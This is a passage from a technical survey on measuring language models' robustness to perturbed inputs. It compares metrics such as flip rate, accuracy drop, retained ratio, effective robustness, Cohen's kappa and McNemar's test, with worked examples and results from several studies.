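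Accuracy changed by no more than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. Among the other 11, the passages raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA by 5.9 points.

Results on most questions barely changed. The 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Some of the new errors were very simple. When asked for 22 ÷ 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 20 in one response without a passage, but in one response with a passage it calculated 11 + 9 as 19.

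### The controls for rerun noise

If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average through chance alone. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both sets from the answers the model gave without a passage and repeating the analysis 1,000 times. They subtracted the estimate from the observed figures.

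Subtracting the whole floor probably removes too much. If a passage raises the probability of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, random variation makes the measured change too high about as often as too low. The measured change therefore averages close to 0.4, but the correction still subtracts 0.13. In one published result on GPQA, the corrected instability of gpt-oss-120b is 1.2 points, although its accuracy fell by 2.1. Instability is the average size of the changes, so it should be at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

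Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that avoids the subtraction. They chose the worst tenth of the questions using half of the answers, then measured the fall on the other half. Worst-tail degradation was higher than the corrected figure in 31 of the 32 combinations, reaching 51.8 points for Mistral Large 3 on MMLU-Pro.

The best evidence that the changes were not pure noise is that they were similar for the same questions in separate sets of answers. Zhang and colleagues split the answers into two halves and computed each question's change separately in each half. The average correlation between the halves was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, whereas pure noise would give about zero. The evidence is weaker for a few combinations, such as gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, where the correlation was 0.22.

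### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found little sign of questions that were fragile for every model, which testers could have removed or treated with caution. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. A typical pair of models shared about 8 of their 50 most damaged questions, compared with 5 expected by chance.

The zero correlation doesn't quite prove that each model has its own fragile questions, because the changes can be positive or negative. Two models could both be unstable on the same question, with one improving and the other getting worse. Correlating the sizes of the changes would test that possibility.

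A model's uncertainty only modestly predicts how much its performance on a question will change. For GPT-5.4, questions whose correctness varied more across runs without a passage tended to change more, with a rank correlation of 0.21 after the analysis separated the two sets of answers. Because the data were limited, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Uncertainty didn't predict whether a question would become easier or harder. This fits Dutta and colleagues' explanation for compressed models, that small disturbances mostly change answers with small margins.

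*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes the same pattern for paraphrases: accuracy stays fairly stable, but individual answers change much more. It interprets the gap between the questions a model can get right and those it gets right reliably as knowledge that the model fails to use. Some of that gap may be luck, since a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten wordings.

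### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the evidence is compatible. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, no model scored above 82% on any dataset without a passage. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 reached about 90% on MMLU-Pro, still well below the 97% average on film reviews. Their results are therefore weak evidence about tasks that models have mastered. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would also predict many changed answers at the accuracies in the MMLU-Pro table. They limit their conclusions to light edits that preserve meaning, and 10,000 tokens of nonsense may not qualify, but passages of only ten tokens also produced some instability.

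Accuracy stays stable while answers change even in the data of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. GPQA had the lowest consistency of their six datasets, but none of the four factors they varied had a statistically significant effect on accuracy there (p-values from 0.28 to 0.95). They conclude that the edits act as noise. Such noise can change many answers but leave accuracy about the same, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

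The studies disagree about how much models differ once accuracy is taken into account. Both include gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 3. On MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found that the two models' accuracies were only 2.5 points apart, but Mistral's instability was more than twice that of gpt-oss-120b and its worst-tail degradation was three times as high. Across their eight models, the correlation between accuracy and instability was −0.69 on GPQA, −0.32 on MMLU-Pro, 0.15 on SimpleQA and 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam. These correlations are imprecise with so few models, but they don't suggest that accuracy could replace a stability test.

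Training can also raise accuracy and instability together. Zhang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 12B on MMLU. They used the probability of the correct option, which has no sampling noise. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, instability from 6.7 to 8.4 points, and worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7. For Qwen3.5 9B, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, while instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3.

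Instability also grew during the early training of OLMo 3, an open model with public intermediate versions. This is less surprising, because a model that gives every option a probability of about 25% has poor accuracy and almost no room for instability, much like the constant classifier. The same floor effect makes models look stable on Humanity's Last Exam, where the highest accuracy was 12.9%.

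Other results support the view that greater competence makes models more stable. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 78.0% to 81.2% and its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Brief reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9% and closed most of its stability gap with GPT-5.5. However, further reasoning didn't reliably reduce the worst losses.

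High accuracy is reasonable evidence that a model will be fairly consistent on a task under light edits. But it doesn't show which of two similarly accurate models is more stable, or how much performance will drop on the most affected questions.

### Accuracy under graded perturbations

Golsefid compared four models on 100 school mathematics problems, which an automated process expanded into 4,473 edited tests. Each kind of edit has five levels of severity. The study measures only correctness, although it uses the terms "output similarity" and "Stability". For ordinary problems, output similarity is 1 if the model's number matches the gold answer to within 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Stability is the average of these scores, weighted by the share of the text that each edit changed. If a model is right when an edit changes 10% of the text and wrong when another changes 40%, its accuracy is 50%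 but its Stability is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

The table shows Stability for the six kinds of edit that preserve the answer, and average output similarity on unedited problems, which equals clean accuracy.

| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typos and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
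| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Extra background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

The two models with the highest clean accuracy hold up well except under conflicting instructions, which fits the idea that more competent models are more robust. The other two models don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o mini is 17 points more accurate than Phi-4-mini on unedited problems, but it does worse when the problem contains irrelevant sentences or extra background. Phi-4-mini loses about 25 points to typos, which hardly affect GPT-4o mini. All four models answered the same 100 problems, so task difficulty can't explain these differences.

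Accuracy across all kinds of test is lower at the highest severity level than on unedited problems. It drops from 0.98 to 0.65 for o4-mini, 0.94 to 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.89 to 0.41 for GPT-4o mini and 0.72 to 0.41 for Phi-4-mini. Much of the drop comes from questions with an impossible premise, which appear only at the highest level, so it is larger than the drop caused by severe edits that leave the answer unchanged.

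Golsefid also reports a Collapse Point, the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own clean accuracy. This measure has the same weakness as the retained ratio, because a less accurate model gets a lower threshold. The threshold is about 71% for GPT-4o mini and 58% for Phi-4-mini, so if both models were at 65% accuracy, only GPT-4o mini would count as collapsed.

The published figures give only a lower limit on how many answers changed. The 25-point loss to typos means that at least about a quarter of Phi-4-mini's answers changed, after weighting by the size of the edit. The true share could be much higher, because changing from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. Golsefid ran every unedited problem three times and could have measured how often the answers changed without any edit, but used the runs only to average the clean accuracy.

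### How internal changes relate to outputs

Chan and colleagues looked inside the model, which the earlier experiments in this section did not. They applied six kinds of edit to encyclopedia passages and used CKA to compare GPT-2's internal representations before and after. They also measured output divergence and negative log-likelihood (NLL). Output divergence is the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the continuations generated from the original and edited passages. NLL is averaged over tokens and is higher when the model assigns them lower probability. The table gives both measures for GPT-2 at an edit rate of 30%. Its NLL on unedited text was 3.92.

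| Edit | Output divergence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Output divergence and NLL often respond differently to the same edits. Random tokens and random words changed the continuation by almost the same amount, but random tokens raised NLL far more. As the rate of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, output divergence rose from 0.88 to 0.93 while NLL fell from 7.21 to 6.73. The definition of NLL may explain part of the difference. The printed formula scores a text by how well the model predicts its tokens, so if that text includes the edits, random tokens raise the score simply because they are hard to predict.

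Ranking the edits by CKA gave a similar order to ranking them by output divergence. Random characters and typos left the representations least similar to the originals, while shuffling left them fairly similar. But typos change how the text splits into tokens. If a typo turns one token into two, every later token shifts by one position. CKA then compares each later word's vector with its neighbour's, so it can fall even if the model represents those words exactly as before. Chan and colleagues point out this problem, which affects four of the six edits.

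Random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens the same, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Shuffling preserved more similarity in the representations and changed the output less than random tokens did. This is some evidence that changes in the representations and the output go together, although it comes from two kinds of edit in one small model. Before computing CKA, Chan and colleagues removed the five dimensions with the most variation, which reduces the risk that a few dimensions dominate the score.

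They also changed the representations directly. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. For each head, they ran the model on the edited text but replaced the head's output with its output on the original text, then measured how far the model's output recovered. Heads that tend to copy earlier tokens into the output gave the most recovery. With random tokens, the rank correlation between a head's copying score and the recovery in NLL was 0.73, after controlling for the head's layer and the size of its weights. Changes inside the model therefore affect its output, but the correlation doesn't establish that copying causes the recovery.

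Comparisons between model families gave no consistent ranking. With 30% random tokens, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models had nearly equal output divergence. NLL rose less in GPT-2, by about 0.86, which would make it look more robust. But its intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the representations vary in, changed more, which would suggest the opposite. The study used no gold labels, so these results don't measure correctness.

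### Predicting fragile inputs from representations

*SALMAN* uses representations to predict which inputs are fragile before anyone edits them. It links each text to its nearest neighbours in a graph and compares how far apart they are in the model's first and last layers. For a text p and a neighbour q, the distortion is

γ(p, q) = distance in the last layer ÷ distance in the first layer.

A text's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours, where γ is the factor by which the model scales the distance between the text and a neighbour. If the model preserves the distance, the neighbour contributes 1 + 1 = 2. If the model doubles or halves it, the neighbour contributes 8 + 0.125 = 8.125. A text therefore scores high when the model exaggerates small differences or erases large ones near it.

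To test the ranking, the study made small deletions, insertions and swaps in the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest, keeping the number of edits equal. It then measured the cosine similarity between each text's output representations before and after the edits, where 1 means the same direction. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the average was 0.999 for the texts rated stable and 0.915 for those rated fragile. The stable texts had the higher average in all six models and both datasets, but the gap was sometimes small, as for GPT-2 on the inference task MNLI (0.999 against 0.990).

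Simpler rankings did worse than the one in *SALMAN*. With synonym-based edits to film reviews, the texts rated stable by a ranking based on the length of the representation moved slightly more than those it rated fragile. A ranking based on the model's gradients showed almost no difference between the two groups, while *SALMAN*'s showed a gap of 0.021. The test compares only the two extremes, so it doesn't show how well the score orders the 98% of texts in between.

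It also supports only half of the score. A text gets a high score if the model erases differences around it, so small edits to such a text should move its last-layer representation less than usual. The risk for these texts is obstinacy, meaning the model may ignore an edit that changes the right answer. Measuring similarity before and after harmless edits can't reveal that failure.

The study doesn't report flips, but its KL divergences for GPT-2 on film reviews allow a rough estimate of how many could have occurred. The divergences averaged 0.19 for the fragile texts and less than 0.000001 for the stable ones. Total variation can't exceed √(KL ÷ 2), which gives upper limits of 0.31 and 0.0006. A flip requires total variation of at least half the margin. If the figures refer to the probabilities of the two labels, almost none of the stable texts can have flipped, while a fragile text with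 the average divergence could have flipped if its margin was below 0.62.

Some evidence links the ranking to correctness. When the study gave fragile texts more weight in an existing robust training method, RoBERTa's accuracy on adversarially edited film reviews rose from 37.67% to 41.22%, while its accuracy on unedited reviews stayed at 94.84%. On RTE, adversarial accuracy rose from 35.49% to 40.75% and clean accuracy stayed at 78.34%, so measuring clean accuracy alone would have missed both gains.

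*SALMAN* also reports better "robustness scores" after weighted training. It describes these scores as measuring changes in representations, but they are the retained ratios that Neerudu and colleagues calculated from task scores. Some of the largest gains are on the grammar task CoLA, where BERT's ratio with verbs removed rose from 0.05 to 0.22. As with GPT-2's high ratio on the same test, that gain may mean only that BERT became worse at noticing missing verbs.

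## Comparing two models when the metrics disagree

Suppose two models, P and Q, answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the gold label "yes". After an edit, P's accuracy falls from 90% to 82% and Q's falls from 60% to 57%.

| Measure | P | Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 8 points | 3 points | Q |
| Retained ratio | 0.91 | 0.95 | Q |
| Perturbed accuracy | 82% | 57% | P |
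| Share of above-chance accuracy retained | 0.80 | 0.70 | P |

The last row subtracts 50 points, the expected score from guessing, before dividing. P keeps 32 of its 40 points above that level, while Q keeps 7 of its 10.

These accuracies don't determine the flip rates, which could be anywhere from 8% to 28% for P and from 3% to 83% for Q. The flip rates depend heavily on how the models guess. If each model reliably answers some questions correctly and guesses on the rest, P reliably answers 80% correctly before the edit and 64% after it, while Q does so for 20% and then 14%. The table gives the expected counts if the models guess at random each time, and if they always guess "yes".

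| | P, random | Q, random | P, always "yes" | Q, always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 770 | 370 | 820 | 570 |
| Right, then wrong | 130 | 230 | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong, then right | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 50 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Flip rate | 18% | 43% | 8% | 3% |

Q flips more than twice as often as P in one case and less than half as often in the other, although all the accuracies stay the same.

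### Correcting for ability and chance

The crudest correction is to exclude models that barely beat guessing. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on identifying the purpose of users' requests, but focuses on the 28 with clean accuracy above 30%, because the drops of near-random models are mostly noise. Among those 28, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy (71.8%) but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exact ratio is uncertain, since the test used 500 requests and one random set of typos. A cut-off also doesn't help compare models like P and Q if both pass it.

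Dividing by above-chance accuracy addresses that comparison, but is unreliable for weak models because the denominator is small. If P and Q guess at random, the standard error is about 0.03 for P's 0.80 and 0.18 for Q's 0.70, even with 1,000 questions, so P's lead on this measure could easily be luck. The correction also requires a chance level, which is ambiguous when one label is much more common than the others.

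Reducing the number of labels can also improve both metrics by chance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, found that merging five sentiment labels into three raised accuracy by 25 points and lowered the flip rate under reversed label numbering by 16 points. A random guess is right 33% of the time with three labels and 20% with five, and two independent guesses also agree more often with three. Part of both gains could therefore come from chance, even if the model understood the reviews no better.

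Another approach is to score only the questions that both models answered correctly at first, so that neither looks more stable just because it had fewer correct answers that could change. In the random-guessing case, P gets 14% of its initially correct answers wrong after the edit, and Q gets 38% wrong. But many of Q's correct answers were lucky guesses. If the original questions were asked again without the edit, Q would get 33% of its initially correct answers wrong and P 6%. To avoid this problem, a tester can run the original questions several times and keep only those that both models reliably get right. P would then get about 10% wrong after the edit and Q 15%, if the edit affects these questions as much as the others that each model can answer without guessing.

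This method makes the test much smaller. Q reliably answers only 200 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so at least 800 drop out, and adding a third model can only shrink the set further. The remaining questions are probably easy, so the results may not hold for harder ones. The method also ignores cases where the edit turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects flip rates for chance agreement. It has the same form as CAPA but compares one model's answers before and after the edit instead of two models' answers. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the model gives each answer. With random guessing, κ is 0.64 for P and 0.14 for Q. If both models say "yes" when they don't know, κ is 0.83 for P and 0.81 for Q. Q flips less than half as often as P in this case, but it says "yes" to about nine questions in ten, so most of its agreement would occur by chance.

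That adjustment can also be unfair. Suppose two models each flip 2% of their answers. κ is 0.96 for a model whose answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no", but only 0.79 for one whose answers are 95% "no", even though "no" may usually be correct. Kappa is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same questions, and it is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer.

### Effective robustness

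Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for clean accuracy by using many other models as a baseline. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, even though it ends one point lower. To put a number on this, they ask how accurate a model with a given clean accuracy would normally be on the harder set. Effective robustness is the difference between its actual accuracy and that expected value:

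ρ = perturbed accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

The function β comes from a straight line fitted to models without special robustness training. Both axes use log-odds, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) for an accuracy a, because the trend is more linear on that scale. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers. On one newly collected set of photographs, the line predicted the accuracy of models without robustness training almost perfectly (r² = 1.00).

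P and Q alone can't define a trend. Suppose that other models follow a line through the origin with a slope of 0.69, which keeps a guessing model at 50%. The line predicts 82% for P and 57% for Q, close to their actual scores, so both have an effective robustness of about zero, and neither is more or less robust than its clean accuracy suggests. With a slope of 0.8, P scores 3.3 points below its prediction and Q 1.0 below. With a slope of 0.6, P scores 3.1 points above and Q 0.9 above. The ranking of P and Q therefore depends on which models the tester chose for the baseline.

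A model can also gain effective robustness while its accuracy under perturbation falls. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers on neighbouring video frames, scoring each group of frames by its worst prediction. On one such dataset, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, a common architecture, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the gain or loss in perturbed accuracy after an intervention. They consider an intervention useful only if both measures are positive.

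Researchers have used effective robustness on language tasks, but they don't appear to have applied it to typos or paraphrases. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) measured it for more than 350 models, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the clean test and 15 other question sets as the shifted tests. Models that saw only a few worked examples in the prompt, or none, were well above the trend for finetuned models. Two training methods designed to improve robustness had no noticeable effect.

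Their results include a real case much like Taori's example. The best finetuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that used worked examples in the prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other 15 sets. The second model therefore has higher effective robustness, but someone with questions from those other sets would have little reason to prefer either.

Scores can also drop on a new test set because its questions are harder for everyone. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by comparing models with people. Models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on passages from the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while a strong human baseline showed little or no drop. A human baseline would also help in tests with heavy typos, which may make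 some questions hard for anyone to read.

A trend may not be as reliable for edited text. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between clean and shifted accuracy in many image tasks but weaker ones for some artificial corruptions, and inserted typos are artificial too. The pattern can also differ between tasks. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared models on 14 language datasets and found that models needing less training data were more robust on some tasks but not on others.

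The averages that Romanou and colleagues published for eight models allow a rough trial. With a line fitted to the log-odds of these averages, all eight models fall within about 2 points of the line for edits to characters and words, so they barely differ on those edits after accounting for clean accuracy. For padding, Qwen3 8B is 11 points below the line and GPT-5 is 7 above. This is only an illustration, because one much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely determines the slope, and the open-weight models' published scores differ between versions of the paper.

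Differences in training data can change which model looks more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with image models trained on YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the clean test came from the other group's training collection. Models score lower on a clean test that doesn't match their training data, which lowers their expected score on the shifted test and makes their actual score look better by comparison. Language models are probably affected in the same way. If a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, its clean accuracy may be inflated, which would make it look fragile when the wording changed.

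### Why a paired test can miss flips

McNemar's test uses only b and c, which here stand for the numbers of answers that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If accuracy hasn't really changed, b and c should be about equal, and the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

A large value is evidence that accuracy changed. Flips in opposite directions cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator, so they make the same drop harder to detect. If Q guesses at random, b is 230 and c is 200, so the statistic is 30² ÷ 430 = 2.1, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.15). If Q says "yes" whenever it doesn't know, b is 30 and c is 0, so the statistic is 30² ÷ 30 = 30, which is highly significant.

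This is reasonable for a test of accuracy. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show that if accuracy hasn't changed, the standard error of the measured drop is √(flip rate ÷ N), where only flips between right and wrong count. For Q, that is 2.1 points with random guessing and 0.5 points without. To check whether a cheaper or faster version of a model has become less accurate, they recommend a one-sided version of the test, which can detect drops as small as 0.3 points if there are enough questions.

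They also criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating flips as a sign of degradation, because flips often occur even when the model hasn't changed. The two papers partly address different questions. Dutta and colleagues say that flips measure the distance between two models, while accuracy measures capability. A compressed model can be far from the original without being worse, and McNemar's test can't detect that distance. The criticism still applies to anyone who reports a flip rate without measuring the noise.

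The size of that noise depends on the task, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so processing the same requests in a different order can slightly change the results. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that reordering alone changed whether the answer was right on 0.3% to 0.4% of MMLU questions and about 6% of problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. Storing the weights in a less precise 8-bit format changed it on 2.6% of MMLU questions, well above the noise, but on 7.1% of MATH500 problems, barely above it. With software designed to give the same result in any order, reruns reproduced every answer exactly.

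Wang and colleagues use McNemar's test to measure stability. They compare how often answers flip after an edit with how often they flip between two runs of the same prompt, rather than comparing right and wrong answers. They asked ten models to rate 200 film reviews from 1 to 5 at a temperature of 0.7, then reversed the meaning of the numbers.

| Model | Flips between reruns | Flips after reversal | p-value |
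|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% | 0.338 |

The reversal had a significant effect on six of the ten models. All ten also changed some answers at temperature zero, and Wang and colleagues attribute those changes entirely to the prompt. That claim is slightly too strong, because *Exact on Paper* shows that temperature zero doesn't remove all the noise. But even the lowest rate of changed answers, 8.5%, is probably too high for noise alone to explain.

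In either version of the test, the p-value depends heavily on the amount of data, so it is not a robustness score. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a significant result for a net change of only 1.8 points. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports no significant difference between two models whose accuracies were 14.3 points apart (p = 0.39). Those figures are consistent with a test of 28 questions, of which eight were answered correctly only by one model and four only by the other.

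The choice of questions can also change the flip rate for the same models. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since they take compute to run but add no information about whether accuracy has changed. This cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the questions that flip. Removing them is sensible for their test, but it would nearly double the flip rate, so rates from the shortened and full sets aren't comparable.

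### Edits searched for against one model

When a search algorithm finds edits that make one model fail, testing a second model on the same edits gives the second an advantage. Suppose models P and Q each give a wrong answer to 10% of random edits of a question they normally get right. If the algorithm can try 20 edits on P, the probability that it finds one that makes P fail is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, that edit makes Q fail only 10% of the time. Two equally robust models would have attack success rates of 88% and 10%. Real models share some weaknesses, which makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it.

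ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the image network ResNet-50 misclassified, shows this effect clearly. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on these photographs, while accuracy rose steeply among models above that level. The usual trend therefore bends at the model used to choose the photographs. For language, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports signs that questions collected to fool a particular model affect that model more than others.

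For a fairer comparison, the tester runs a separate search against each model, with the same algorithm and number of attempts, and then tests each model on both sets of edits. If P fails on the edits found for Q about as often as Q fails on those found for P, the results give no reason to call either model more robust. Searching against a third model takes less computation, but it may disadvantage whichever of the two resembles that model more. Random edits chosen in advance avoid this problem, although they don't measure the worst case.

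### Which measure to trust

Perturbed accuracy is the natural metric for someone who needs correct answers to messy text. On 100 edited questions, P answers 25 more correctly than Q, and a higher retained ratio for Q doesn't make up for that. The same reasoning counts against ranking GPT-2 first simply because it retained most of its lower scores.

The main argument against perturbed accuracy is that it mixes robustness with general ability. P may score higher only because it is more capable overall, so its score doesn't show whether its training made it resistant to typos. To test that, a developer can compare the same model with and without the training, as relative robustness does. Perturbed accuracy also requires gold labels that are still correct after the edit.

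In Brittlebench, the order of six models changed in some way in 63% of cases. *perturber* describes this as a reversal of two models in 63% of cases, which overstates how often edits reverse a comparison between two models. Six models form 15 pairs, so if only one pair had swapped each time, about 4% of pairs would have reversed. The true share is higher because some edits reordered several models, but a gap as large as 25 points is unlikely to reverse under most edits.

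The case for flip rate is that it needs no labels, so a company can measure it on its own users' requests, and that it counts errors that cancel out in overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add that in a multi-step system, one changed answer may trigger an irreversible action. Accuracy is a poor substitute for flip rate here, even if it predicts stability across tasks of different difficulty.

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of multiple-choice questions and counted a flip if the model didn't choose the same option in every order. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 55% of MMLU questions. Asking it to reason first almost removed its bias towards particular positions, with the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions of the right answer falling from 5.6 to 0.8 points. But it still flipped on 53% of the questions.

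A model that always refuses to answer has a flip rate of 0 and an output consistency of 1 if refusals count as answers. If the tester leaves refusals out, the flip rate covers only the questions the model answered, which may be the easy ones. Hanna and Feng tested a less extreme case, in which the model writes an answer without seeing the options and a program picks the option most similar to it. The order of the options can't affect the result, so the flip rate is zero, but accuracy falls sharply. A low flip rate therefore matters only if the model is also accurate enough to be useful, and checking that requires at least a sample of labelled questions.

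A model can also become more stable without losing accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell 7.6 points from 20.3% when it first wrote an answer without seeing the options and a language model then matched that answer to one of them. Its accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement.

Shared invariance is most useful when one model replaces another. Users and software may have adapted to the old model's behaviour, and a measure such as Hard-SCoPE shows which harmless edits change the new model's output but didn't change the old model's. Neither model's accuracy shows this, and the new model's flip rate doesn't distinguish new sensitivities from those the old model already had.

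Shared invariance penalizes a new model for responding to changes that the old model wrongly ignored. A replacement that always refuses would also get a perfect Hard-SCoPE score, since its answer never changes. Shared invariance is therefore more useful for finding changes for a person to review than for deciding which model is better.

### The numbers needed to check a ranking

On yes-or-no questions, a reader can recover all the counts in the table for P and Q from the number of questions, the clean accuracy, the perturbed accuracy and the flip rate. Those four figures also give the accuracy drop, the retained ratio, the attack success rate and the result of McNemar's test on each model. With more than two options, the reader also needs the share of questions on which the model switched from one wrong answer to another.

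Two more figures guard against noise and empty stability. One is the rerun flip rate, averaged over the original and edited texts. The other is how often the model gives each answer before and after the edit, with refusals counted as an answer. For P and Q with random guessing, a complete report would look like this:

| For 1,000 questions | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 82% | 57% |
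| Flip rate | 18% | 43% |
| Average rerun flip rate | 14% | 41.5% |
| "Yes" / "no" / refused, before and after | 50 / 50 / 0% | 50 / 50 / 0% |

Most of the flips in both models are noise, based on the rerun rates. The edit adds 4 points to P's flip rate and 1.5 to Q's, so Q's much higher flip rate doesn't mean the edit affected it more. But Q also had far fewer known answers to lose, so P still retains the larger share of its above-chance accuracy.

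These figures depend on the quality of the edits, so the report should also give the share of edits in a hand-checked sample that left the gold label correct, and name any model the tester used to search for edits. Even simple editing code can go wrong. When *perturber*'s developers measured how well each edit preserved meaning, they found two defects in their code.
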